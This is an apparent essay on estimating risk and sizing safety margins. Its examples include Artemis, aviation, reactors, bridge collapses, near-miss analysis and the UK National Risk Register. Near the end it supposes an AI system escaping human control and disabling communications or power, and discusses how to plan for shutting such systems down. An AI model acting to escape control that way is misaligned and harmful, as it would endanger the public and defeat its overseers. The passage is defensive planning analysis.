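The Artemis III landing plan of early 2026 met several of the conditions for a high ratio. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* lists the new elements, including refuelling in space, the lander, the spacesuits and a landing near the Moon's south pole. The panel said this "stacking of firsts" increased the risk, and it wanted assurance that schedule pressure would not override safety work. A reasonable ratio would have been at least 2, or 4 if the schedule had the same priority as safety.

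NASA revised the plan on 27 February. It now intends to test one or both landers with Orion in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land them on the Moon without a crew before astronauts use them in 2028. Spreading the new steps over several missions should reduce overlooked risk, and the tests could reveal hazards while nobody is aboard. But the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* also reports gaps in NASA's testing of the landers and its analysis of crew survival, and NASA would not be able to rescue a crew stranded on the Moon.

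### Declining to give a number

Before Artemis I, the uncrewed test flight of 2022, NASA put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125 (Wattles, *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*). A margin ratio of 4 would raise that to 1 in 25. Orion returned safely, but its heat shield had unexpected cracks and missing pieces. NASA investigated for more than a year and then changed the return path for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew.

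NASA officials refused to give a figure for Artemis II. Lori Glaze, the official in charge of exploration systems, said on 12 March 2026, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it." John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said there was too little data. He said that new rockets fail about half the time on their first flight, and that a programme with regular launches might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by its second or third. Artemis II was probably somewhere in between. But these were chances that the mission would not go to plan, which is much more likely than losing the crew, so nobody could compare them with a limit on crew loss.

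Honeycutt also doubted what the calculated probabilities meant. NASA's models ranked micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the biggest risk to astronauts, yet both Shuttle losses began with damage during launch. This is a good reason not to trust a PRA result on its own, and it is also the reason for adding a margin. NASA could have published the calculated risk with an allowance for overlooked hazards and a wide uncertainty range. Without any figure, outsiders could not tell whether the known risk was low enough to allow for hazards NASA had missed.

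Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 (Stahl 2026, *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*) and took its crew around the Moon and back. Fifteen minutes before a crucial engine burn, the crew received a warning of a possible cabin leak (Dobrijevic 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*). Their safe return is weak evidence of how large the risk was, because a crew facing a 1 in 200 chance of death would survive 99.5 percent of the time, and a crew facing a 1 in 10 chance would still survive 90 percent of the time.

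## Using failures to correct the size of a margin

One safe flight is weak evidence about Artemis, but a long record of flights and failures can show whether a margin is the right size. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that jetliner engineers have no other way to know. A safety-critical aircraft system must commonly average at least a billion hours between failures. One copy would have to run for 114,000 years to demonstrate that, so regulators test the parts, combine the results in a model and approve the aircraft before it carries passengers. Downer thinks no test or model is good enough to support such a figure, yet service records have usually confirmed it. He argues that this is because each new jetliner closely resembles the last, so regulators are in practice relying on the record of earlier models, whose crashes led to many of the design changes.

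Several margins covered so far also came from experience. Aircraft designers adopted a factor of 1.5 after seeing that aircraft with about that margin flew safely, Benjamin and colleagues took their margin ratios from flight records, and a bank's trading multiplier rises with its number of bad days. The Eurocode factors are a partial exception, because committees calculate them from a target chance of failure. But those calculations use measured variation in loads and materials, so they leave out any cause that has not yet appeared. In *Failed Bridges*, reviewed by Happy Pontist (2010), the engineer Joachim Scheer found hardly any failure that more detailed calculation would have prevented. Either the designers had never considered the cause, or someone had been grossly reckless.

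### Reliability growth

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find the causes of failures and remove them. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves of the same form to the early flights of four launchers:

chance of loss on flight n = A × e^(−0.018n)

The starting chance of loss, A, was 72 percent for Molniya and Soyuz, 43 percent for Atlas, 36 percent for Delta and 13 percent for the Shuttle. In all four cases, the chance fell by about 1.8 percent of its current value with each flight, halving roughly every 40 flights. On this curve, the chance for Atlas falls from 43 percent to 21 percent after 40 flights and 10 percent after 80. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the shared rate to a shared policy of changing the vehicle's design or operation whenever a failure revealed a cause.

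The Shuttle curve is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from the hindsight analysis, not from a count of losses. Risk also falls this quickly only while overlooked hazards make up most of it. The known risk on Molniya and Soyuz fell by just 0.09 percent per flight, so it took about 770 flights to halve.

J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, had described a similar pattern in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964). His equipment included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to SaRS, the UK's Safety and Reliability Society. Duane divided the number of failures so far by the hours of testing so far, then plotted this average failure rate against the hours, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line, which corresponds to:

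average failure rate = a × t^(−β)

Here t is the testing time, a is a constant and β is the growth slope. *Duane plots*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a 1,500-hour test with eight failures and a slope of 0.437. The average over the whole test is one failure per 187.5 hours. But that average includes early failures whose causes engineers have since removed, so the current time between failures is longer, at 187.5 ÷ (1 − 0.437), or about 333 hours.

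On Duane's curve, each halving of the failure rate takes longer than the one before. With a slope of 0.437, a halving requires about five times as much total testing, or 7,300 hours, and the next would bring the total to nearly 36,000. NIST expects slopes between 0.3 and 0.6, so a halving takes three to ten times as much total testing. Common faults show up early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to appear.

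Improvement can also stop, or never begin. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, by Harry Jones of NASA, examines 14 sets of failure data. In ten, the failure rate fell, usually within the first dozen failures, and ended at an average of 17 percent of its initial level. In the other four, it rose to between two and five times its initial level. The initial levels depend on very few failures, so chance may have exaggerated both the falls and the rises. Even so, an organisation should not assume that a new system is getting safer just because people are using it.

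### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a system has run n times without failing. If its true chance of failure is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

A record of n trials without a failure rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger were consistent with any risk of loss up to about 1 in 8 per flight. To show that the risk was below 1 in 200, NASA would have needed about 600 flights without a loss.

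Concorde made about 50,000 flights in its 27 years of service. Even if none had crashed, that would have shown only that the risk was below about 1 in 17,000 per flight. One did crash, in 2000, and Downer concludes that Concorde's radical design made it about ten times less reliable than ordinary jets. A single crash can't establish that, because an aircraft type that crashes on average once in 500,000 flights still has about a 10 percent chance of a crash in its first 50,000.

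Reactor accidents raise the same difficulty. The 4 percent chance of three or more core melts by the end of 2012, if the Reactor Safety Study was right, comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. With 0.754 core melts expected, the chance is:

1 − e^(−0.754) × (1 + 0.754 + 0.754² ÷ 2) ≈ 4%

The prediction was therefore probably too low, but reaching even that tentative conclusion took decades and three accidents. The same data cannot show whether reactors have become safer. Only one of the three accidents happened in the last 11,000 reactor-years, but at a constant rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years, a stretch that long would still have at most one accident about 35 percent of the time. Downer cites estimates of the rate from one serious meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600, depending on what counts as an accident.

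### When failures can correct a margin

Downer attributes the reliability of jetliners to extensive service experience, designs that change slowly, and a habit of investigating failures and acting on the results. In other industries, it also matters whether the industry can survive the failure and whether investigators can trace it to a cause.

| Condition | Aviation | Large bridges | Reactors | Liability insurance |
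|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are frequent enough to learn from | Yes, because there are so many flights | No, major collapses of one type are rare | No, three core melts by 2012 | Yes for ordinary claims, no for new latent hazards |
| The industry survives them | Yes | Yes | So far, at great cost | Usually, though Lloyd's came close to collapse |
| Someone investigates | Yes, sometimes for years | Yes, often through a public inquiry | Yes | Often only after claims grow unexpectedly |
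| Investigators can trace the cause | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes only decades after the exposure |
| The system stays similar | Yes | No, new spans get longer and lighter | Partly, with several types and local variations | No, products, laws and court rulings change |

Aviation is the only one of the four that meets all five conditions, and manufacturers have given up commercial advantages to keep it that way. Electronic flight controls and composite materials save weight and fuel, but airliner makers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. Downer cites a calculation that, by the late 1990s, someone would have had to take a random flight every day for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash.

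Reactors fall short mainly because they are too few and too different from one another. Only about 400 were operating before Fukushima. After Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that the designs involved had little bearing on the safety of plants elsewhere. Downer points out that, by the same logic, years without an accident at one plant are no reassurance about a different one. He accepts that some lessons carry over, such as not putting every backup generator underground.

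Liability insurers can adjust their reserves for car accidents every year, but asbestos claims came decades after they had sold the policies, too late to correct the margin on them.

Even in aviation, someone has to act on what investigators find. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations fell short, according to a report in September (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) reported in August that aircraft were still getting too close to one another. In November a National Academies report warned of continuing risks at the same airport (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

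### How success erodes margins

Engineers usually increase a margin after a failure and are tempted to reduce it after a long run of success. Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker studied 143 structural accidents in 1977 and found this pattern behind some of the best-known bridge collapses. The forensic engineer Sean Brady summarises the causes:

| Year | Bridge | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron beams buckled sideways |
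| 1879 | Tay, Britain | The structure could not resist the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Members under compression buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, US | Wind set the deck moving |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel plates with small imperfections and welding stresses buckled |

Engineers considered each type of bridge well established and kept making it longer or lighter, until an effect that had been unimportant in earlier examples became large enough to destroy a bridge. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 on the George Washington Bridge, which had opened nine years earlier. Sibly and Walker thought that later designers had forgotten the basis of their methods and the limits of the methods' validity.

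A good record can also persuade the people who are supposed to check the design. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 opposed that form of construction but virtually admitted approving the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to be working.

The collapses came 28 to 33 years apart, which Petroski suggested is about one professional generation, long enough for engineers to lose touch with the reasons behind a design. In the early 1990s he predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables fixed directly to towers, would fail around 2000 (Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*), but none did. In 2004 he argued that two new footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, had fulfilled the prediction. Officials had closed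 both because they swayed so much, but neither had collapsed or was cable-stayed. After a highway bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that the date might still fit the pattern, but he later excluded that collapse because undersized steel plates had caused it.

A prediction this flexible is hard to prove wrong. The collapses behind it came from a much larger set of accidents, and Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as a point for discussion. Petroski expects the next test around 2030. Sibly and Walker's explanation of why the bridges failed has better support than the timing, and the footbridges fit it well. Designers left out the sideways push of people walking because it had made little difference to earlier footbridges, but it mattered on these two.

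The same erosion took less than five years at NASA. Benjamin and colleagues cite William Starbuck and Frances Milliken's argument that 24 successful flights gave NASA the confidence to keep "fine-tuning" the Shuttle until it broke. Those flights did not justify such confidence, and there was direct evidence of danger. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, quoted in Cooke's *Learning from Incidents* (2003), found that neither NASA nor the designer of the seals had "responded adequately to internal warnings".

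### Testing to destruction

Engineers can cause failures in tests instead of waiting for accidents, and this works well for common faults. Twenty tests have an 88 percent chance of revealing a flaw that causes failure 1 time in 10, but only a 2 percent chance of revealing one that causes failure 1 time in 1,000. Tests of separate parts also tend to miss interactions, such as hot gas escaping through a seal in the Shuttle's rocket and striking the fuel tank. Benjamin and colleagues note that testing a whole vehicle under flight conditions might reveal these interactions, but that such tests usually cost too much to repeat often enough to show that the risk is low.

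A test also has to resemble real use in the ways that matter, and engineers may not know what those are. To certify a jet engine, they run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. According to Downer, they still disagree about what kind of bird to use, how many to fire and how fast. Before the Passerelle Solferino opened in Paris, 150 people danced on it to a beat meant to reveal any tendency to sway, but the bridge still swayed on opening day. When a footbridge moves, pedestrians fall into step to keep their balance, which makes it sway more.

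### Near misses and precursors

Near misses are attractive as evidence because they are much more common than accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that an industry learning only from accidents and serious incidents has less to learn from as it gets safer.

Counts of incidents, however, have been poor predictors of deaths. *Up Where We Belong?* (Barnett, 1997) compared major US airlines from 1990 to early 1996 and found that those with more incidents had a slightly lower passenger death risk, a correlation of −0.10. Counting only serious accidents gave an even more negative correlation, −0.34. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per flight doubled on US domestic routes while the death risk fell by two thirds. With so few airlines and fatal crashes to compare, the correlations may be due to chance. Careful airlines may also report more incidents.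 Either way, a raw count is a poor basis for setting a margin, and the same caution applies to AI incident reports.

Investigating near misses is more useful than counting them, provided people recognise the danger. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. In 1989 the crew of a Boeing 747 misjudged a landing in fog near Heathrow and cleared a hotel by a few feet. Nobody could overlook that, but a controller who almost confuses two call signs may never mention it, as Downer notes in a book review for the LSE.

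Near misses can make people less careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger and take more risk the next time (abstract in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

Precursor analysis avoids this by estimating how close each event came to an accident. In the earlier PRA example, a plant's main pump fails in 1 year out of 100, and the backup fails to start 1 time in 100. Across a hundred such plants, a main pump would fail about once a year, but a plant would overheat this way only about once a century. Each main pump failure is a precursor with a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an accident. If regulators see 20 of these failures in five years instead of the expected five, they can multiply their estimate of this risk by four without waiting for a plant to overheat.

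The 1 in 100 chance that the backup fails still comes from the PRA, and it may be much too low if one cause can stop both pumps. Analysts also have to recognise an event as a step towards an accident, so the method is better at correcting estimates of underappreciated hazards than at finding unknown ones.

Bridge failures give a rough idea of how well warning signs predict collapse. Brady reports that there were warnings before every collapse in Sibly and Walker's pattern. Before Tacoma Narrows, wind had caused small undulations in the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive swings in the Thousand Islands Bridge. But cable-stayed bridges also showed warning signs in the 1990s and early 2000s. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, the cables moved from side to side by as much as 4 feet. Engineers fitted dampers to several of these bridges, and by 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had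 suffered a dramatic collapse. We can't tell from this record whether the dampers prevented a collapse or the vibrations would never have caused one.

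## Planning for threats that no national risk register lists

Regulators can use an aircraft's service record to correct its safety margins, but no country has had enough pandemics or national blackouts to correct its emergency plans in the same way. Many governments instead list the emergencies they think could happen and prepare for those. The UK has published such a list, the National Risk Register, since 2008. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026.

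The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, written for the 2023 edition, says that no assessment can identify every possible risk. The register therefore needs to allow for emergencies it does not list.

### How a risk gets onto the register

Each risk belongs to a government department, which writes a scenario with the help of experts. Older internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry explains how officials chose among the proposed scenarios. They generally wanted evidence that an event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For a deliberate attack, they wanted credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable. Either kind of event also had to be serious enough to challenge central government. Officials avoided listing several scenarios with similar consequences.

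A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would admit even an event expected once in 100,000 years, but the demand for evidence is harder to meet. Officials could leave a risk off the list and place it "under review" if they had too little evidence to assess it, as is usually the case with a new hazard.

The 2026 edition has 95 entries, of which 87 are standalone risks and 8 are linked scenarios (UK government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). Defence Online (2026) reports that seven are new, including cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure, interference in the democratic process, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. The government removed one risk, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the UK now depends much less on them.

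### Scoring a reasonable worst case

The department describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk once it has set aside highly unlikely extremes. It then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for attacks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives the scales:

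| Score | Likelihood over the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Departments use deaths, cost and other measures to score seven kinds of impact from 0 to 5: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials combine these scores into one impact score and plot it against likelihood on a grid.

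Because the periods differ, two risks with the same likelihood score on the grid can have different chances of happening in any one year. A flood with a 5 percent chance over five years and a cyberattack with a 5 percent chance over two years both score 4, but the flood has about a 1 percent chance each year and the cyberattack about 2.5 percent.

Panels of outside experts then challenge the scores. The UK government (2025) had set up five panels by mid-2025 and planned three more, and it was also testing red teams, which attack the reasoning behind a plan. These reviewers can correct a poor estimate but are less well placed to notice that a risk is missing from the register. The 2025 register lists five tasks for them, such as resolving inconsistent scores and identifying uncertainty, none of which is to propose a missing risk. Experts have a better chance to do that earlier, when the government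 consults them on what to include.

### What the worst case leaves out

The pandemic entry shows what a "reasonable worst case" excludes. In a version written after Covid and released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), no measures slow the disease and half the population falls ill. Of those who fall ill, 4 percent need hospital care and 2.5 percent die. In a population of about 67 million, that means 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and about 840,000 dead.

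A separate entry covers an outbreak of a new infectious disease that kills 25 percent of the people who catch it. In that scenario, border measures, isolation and contact tracing hold the outbreak to 2,000 cases, so about 500 people die. According to the document, failed containment could lead to a pandemic, which is "covered under a separate risk". But the pandemic entry assumes a death rate of 2.5 percent. Neither scenario describes a disease that infects half the country and kills a quarter of those infected, which would mean more than 8 million deaths.

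There are reasons to think such a disease is very unlikely. In the outbreak scenario, people show symptoms before or when they become infectious, which makes a deadly virus easier to contain. Planners also have to set a limit, because planning for every imaginable catastrophe would cost too much and might persuade local officials that preparation was hopeless. Even so, an outcome that is ten times as deadly and a tenth as likely adds as much to expected deaths. Insurers who know that their records omit the worst outcomes can add a loading for them. The register has no equivalent step, so its scores describe one point on the range of possible disasters and leave out everything worse.

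The impact scale also hides extremes. Each band of deaths is about five times as large as the one below, up to 1,000 deaths, and anything above that scores 5. The pandemic scenario therefore gets the same score for deaths as an accident that kills 1,500 people, though it would score 9 if the bands continued at the same rate. Anyone using the grid to divide a budget would have to go back to the scenarios to see the difference.

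### Disease X

The UK register does cover one kind of unknown cause. Its pandemic entry includes "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has yet identified. The government rates the pandemic risk as catastrophic, with a 5 to 25 percent chance over five years. The BCI, an institute for business continuity managers, reports in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) that only a pandemic and a water supply failure stand out as both potentially catastrophic and highly likely.

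A rough historical check supports the rating. The world had five widely recognised respiratory pandemics between 1918 and 2026: the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and Covid. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic in a five-year period is about 21 percent. Counting only 1918 and Covid, the two that killed the most people in the UK, gives about 9 percent. Both results fall within the government's range, though a rate based on two events could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

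Official estimates still differ. Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, reported in June that the UK Health Security Agency put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25 percent over five years. That is one likelihood band above the estimate in the national risk register published a month later. The two may describe pandemics of different severity, since a mild pandemic is more likely than one that makes half the country ill. A planner who uses either figure needs to know how severe a pandemic it refers to.

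Disease X is a useful model for other allowances because it lets planners prepare for a category of threat, in this case pandemics, without identifying the specific cause. The history of pandemics gives a rough frequency, and the biology of infection limits how a virus can spread. The method works less well for a category with no past events, and it makes no provision for a disaster of an entirely new kind, because someone must first have recognised the category.

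### Preparing for consequences instead of causes

For everything else, the UK relies on common-consequence planning. Officials look for effects that many listed risks share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land and the loss of essential services, and build capabilities to deal with those effects whatever caused them. The capabilities the government cites include national stockpiles and expert response teams.

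This invented example shows how the listed risks can set the size of the capability:

| Scenario | Casualties | People without water | People needing shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 500 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Chemical leak | 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Cyberattack on water supply | 100 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Capability needed | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

The planner takes the largest figure in each column. Suppose an unlisted fault in pumping equipment cuts off 600,000 people and injures 300. The capability is large enough, even though nobody had thought of the fault. This is the main attraction of the approach, and why the 2025 register is meant to represent the range of risks without capturing every one.

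The way planners build this protection limits it. An unlisted disaster with 10,000 casualties would overwhelm a service prepared for 2,000, and so would some combinations of listed disasters. If the flood and the cyberattack happened together, 1.2 million people could be without water, and the same crews would have to deal with both. Under the older internal guidance, planners assessed each event on its own. They also reserved specific plans mainly for the gravest risks and used generic planning for those with limited or moderate impact. The response to an unlisted catastrophe would therefore depend on capabilities meant for smaller emergencies, unless the catastrophe resembled one with its own plan.

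The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, found that this weakness persists. It called current plans largely out of date because they deal with a power cut, a cyberattack or a loss of water, but not with several emergencies at once or one that sets off another. The government has started to look at such combinations by mapping response plans for cascading effects, and in 2025 it began work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to assess its capabilities against a wider range of scenarios. The pilot's approach suits unlisted hazards because it starts with what the country can cope with and asks which events would exceed that.

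Covid exposed a further weakness in planning for consequences. Such plans cover what happens after harm has occurred, so they can prepare a country to treat the sick and bury the dead without preparing it to stop the disease. The UK government's current pandemic strategy tries to correct this by organising preparations around five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual contact, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. Masks and ventilation help against many respiratory pathogens, known or unknown, and mosquito control helps against many mosquito-borne diseases. There are far fewer routes than pathogens, so a list of routes is much more likely to be complete.

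### AI in the UK register

The register covers acute risks, meaning discrete events that need an emergency response. The UK government separately assesses long-term problems as chronic risks, including AI, climate change and resistance to antibiotics. Its first public assessment of these, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025), covers 26 risks.

AI still affects the acute entries, because departments must now show how chronic risks could make their acute risks worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Under this approach, AI changes the likelihood of familiar emergencies.

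In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis, the responsible Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. He did not promise to add them to the national register or estimate their likelihood. The guide to the July edition does not mention loss of control among the new or most significant risks.

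Treating AI separately as a chronic risk suits its gradual effects on jobs or public trust, which do not call for an emergency response, but is less suited to a sudden loss of control. If an AI system disabled communications or power over a few days, this would be a discrete event needing an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. According to the 2025 register, officials do not use the usual probability and impact scores for chronic risks because these work poorly for slow and widespread problems. A sudden AI emergency classed as a chronic risk therefore does not appear on the grid that local emergency planners use.

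The register already includes risks whose probability can't be calculated from past cases. A nuclear miscalculation between other countries, for example, has never led to a nuclear exchange. The lack of a record is one reason for leaving loss of control of AI off the register, but an entry could give a wide range of uncertainty, as the nuclear one must. Its main use would be to make departments work out what they would need. Common-consequence planning would help with some of the effects, such as a power cut, but responders might also need ways to isolate or shut down computer systems, which a plan built for floods and fires would not supply.

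### Switzerland, Finland and the United States

For its 2020 national risk analysis, Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection examined 44 hazards and described each at three levels of intensity: considerable, major and extreme. It compared hazards using the major scenario, much as the UK uses its reasonable worst case, but planners could also read what the extreme one would involve. This made it clear that the major scenario was not the limit. Writing three scenarios takes more work, though, and the extreme one is still only as bad as its writers can imagine.

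Finland gives more weight to what society must keep running. It organises its national security strategy around vital functions, such as leadership, internal security, the supply of essential goods and the population's ability to cope, and ministries plan how to maintain them in any crisis. In March 2020, when many countries were short of masks, Finland could release some from its emergency stockpile. This gave the country some time, but it soon had to import more, and an early shipment from China proved unfit for hospital use.

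The United States has separately studied the extreme risks that the UK method sets aside. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required an assessment of events that could seriously set back human civilisation. Willis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. The Act also required a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, which is common-consequence planning on a larger scale.

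The evidence for these six hazards differs. Astronomers can use craters and surveys of the sky to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. The assessment considers AI alongside hazards that have such a record, which the UK's separate registers do not. But it is still a list, and Congress named most of the hazards on it in advance. Although Congress added a general category for emerging technologies, an unknown natural hazard would have had no place on the list.

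### Why the UK planned for influenza

Before Covid, the UK's worst-case pandemic was influenza. An older national assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) named its pandemic entry after influenza. Officials assumed that a plan for influenza would also work for other airborne diseases, since any of them could spread quickly and would have few immediate remedies.

The assumption was partly right, because Covid also filled hospitals, kept staff at home and spread across the world within weeks. But the original form of Covid took about five days to pass from one person to the next. Influenza typically takes about three, which leaves little time to trace contacts, so a government that expects influenza has less reason to build a large tracing system than one that expects a coronavirus.

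The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) identified five major flaws in the UK's risk assessments. Officials relied too heavily on the single scenario of pandemic influenza. They concentrated on coping with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing its spread. They paid too little attention to how risks combine, and too little to long-term risks and the people most vulnerable to them. Finally, they did not link the assessments closely enough to a strategy for responding. According to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, one result was that planners treated a certain amount of illness and death as inevitable and did not consider suppressing the disease.

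A new disease was still a known hazard. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* account quotes the finding that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, and officials had come close to foreseeing one. The 2017 register listed emerging infectious diseases separately from influenza, with an estimate that an outbreak might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid has since killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. In 2016 health officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, in Exercise Alice, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. In 2018 the World Health Organization added Disease X to its list of research priorities.

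So the list included the hazard, but at a small fraction of its eventual size. Like the foam that struck the Space Shuttle, it was an underappreciated hazard, and a longer list would not have helped. Giving a range of severities might have helped, because an entry that ran from 100 deaths to 100,000 would have shown how much depended on containing the disease early.

### Failing to foresee and failing to act

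Planning for the wrong disease does not explain all of the failures. The report on Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, concluded that the UK could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe one. The Inquiry found that the government had not learned the lessons. Officials had identified the hazard, rehearsed a severe scenario and received a written warning, but still did not build the capacity to respond.

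South Korea changed its rules on testing after a MERS outbreak in 2015 infected 186 people there and killed 38. Officials had struggled to test for the virus, and the change allowed emergency approval of new tests. In early 2020 it took the country only weeks to start testing for Covid on a large scale. South Korea had the advantage of a recent and frightening failure in a real outbreak, whereas Britain's warning came from an exercise. This fits the finding that airlines learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

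Other recent emergencies divide in the same way:

| Event | UK register or assessment beforehand | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic ash closes airspace, 2010 | No entry, although scientists had warned of the risk | An entry, and an agreed level of ash that jet engines could tolerate |
| Covid, 2020 | Influenza at full scale, new diseases at a small scale | A realistic scale, and the means to test and trace |
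| Faulty CrowdStrike update crashes computers, 2024 | Entries for cyberattacks and for failures in banking and telecoms | An entry for one mistake disabling many sectors |
| Closure of the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Disruption to oil trade routes, rated 1–5% | Nothing in the list itself |

The ash cloud from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull shows how much a little preparation can matter. Regulators had no agreed safe level of ash, so they kept aircraft away from any detectable amount, and airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights in under a week. The airspace reopened once regulators and engine makers agreed on a limit, which they could have done years earlier. Volcanic eruptions then appeared in the 2012 register.

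The government is often slow to add a hazard to the register, even after it has occurred. The January 2025 register mentioned the CrowdStrike outage in its foreword but had no entry for a similar failure. The government added one in July 2026, two years after the outage. The delay was not due to a fixed timetable, because the government had moved to what it calls a dynamic process, in which departments can update a risk at any time. Local planners who work from the register can therefore find no entry for a hazard that has been widely reported.

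The list did better in the past year. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes emergencies that needed a cross-government response, including heatwaves, drought, storms, two terrorist attacks and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. Nearly all belonged to categories in the 2025 register. An outbreak of meningitis B in Kent matched no entry, and health services dealt with it using vaccines and antibiotics. But these were mostly familiar emergencies of moderate size, so they are weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar catastrophe.

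After Covid, a House of Lords committee criticised the government in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) for looking only two years ahead, for secrecy, and for paying too little attention to unlikely disasters and to emergencies that set off others. It argued for building general resilience instead of trying to predict each crisis. The government took up some of this in 2023, when it began assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two and published more of the classified assessment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wanted the separate study of chronic risks to cover the next 15 to 25 years and include extreme risks. The Lords were still complaining about single-emergency plans in 2026, which suggests that the government finds it harder to change its preparations than its documents.

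### How well horizon scanning works

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of new risks and opportunities. It is the obvious way to find risks nobody has thought of yet, but organisations rarely check their old predictions, although conservation scientists do.

In 2009 William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge and colleagues held the first global scan of emerging issues in conservation. Specialists proposed topics, scored them, discussed the best candidates and chose 15 that were important but not yet widely known. Ten years later, in *Ten Years On* (2019), Sutherland and colleagues reviewed what had become of them:

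| Outcome after ten years | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 | 33% |
| Moderate effects | 6 | 40% |
| Low effects | 1 | 7% |
| Had not emerged | 3 | 20% |

The hit rate is therefore 33 percent, or 73 percent if moderate effects count. The five successes included microplastics, meat grown from cells, and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Microplastics alone might justify the exercise, since few people outside marine science were discussing them in 2009. The review also found that conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the topics and more involved in them.

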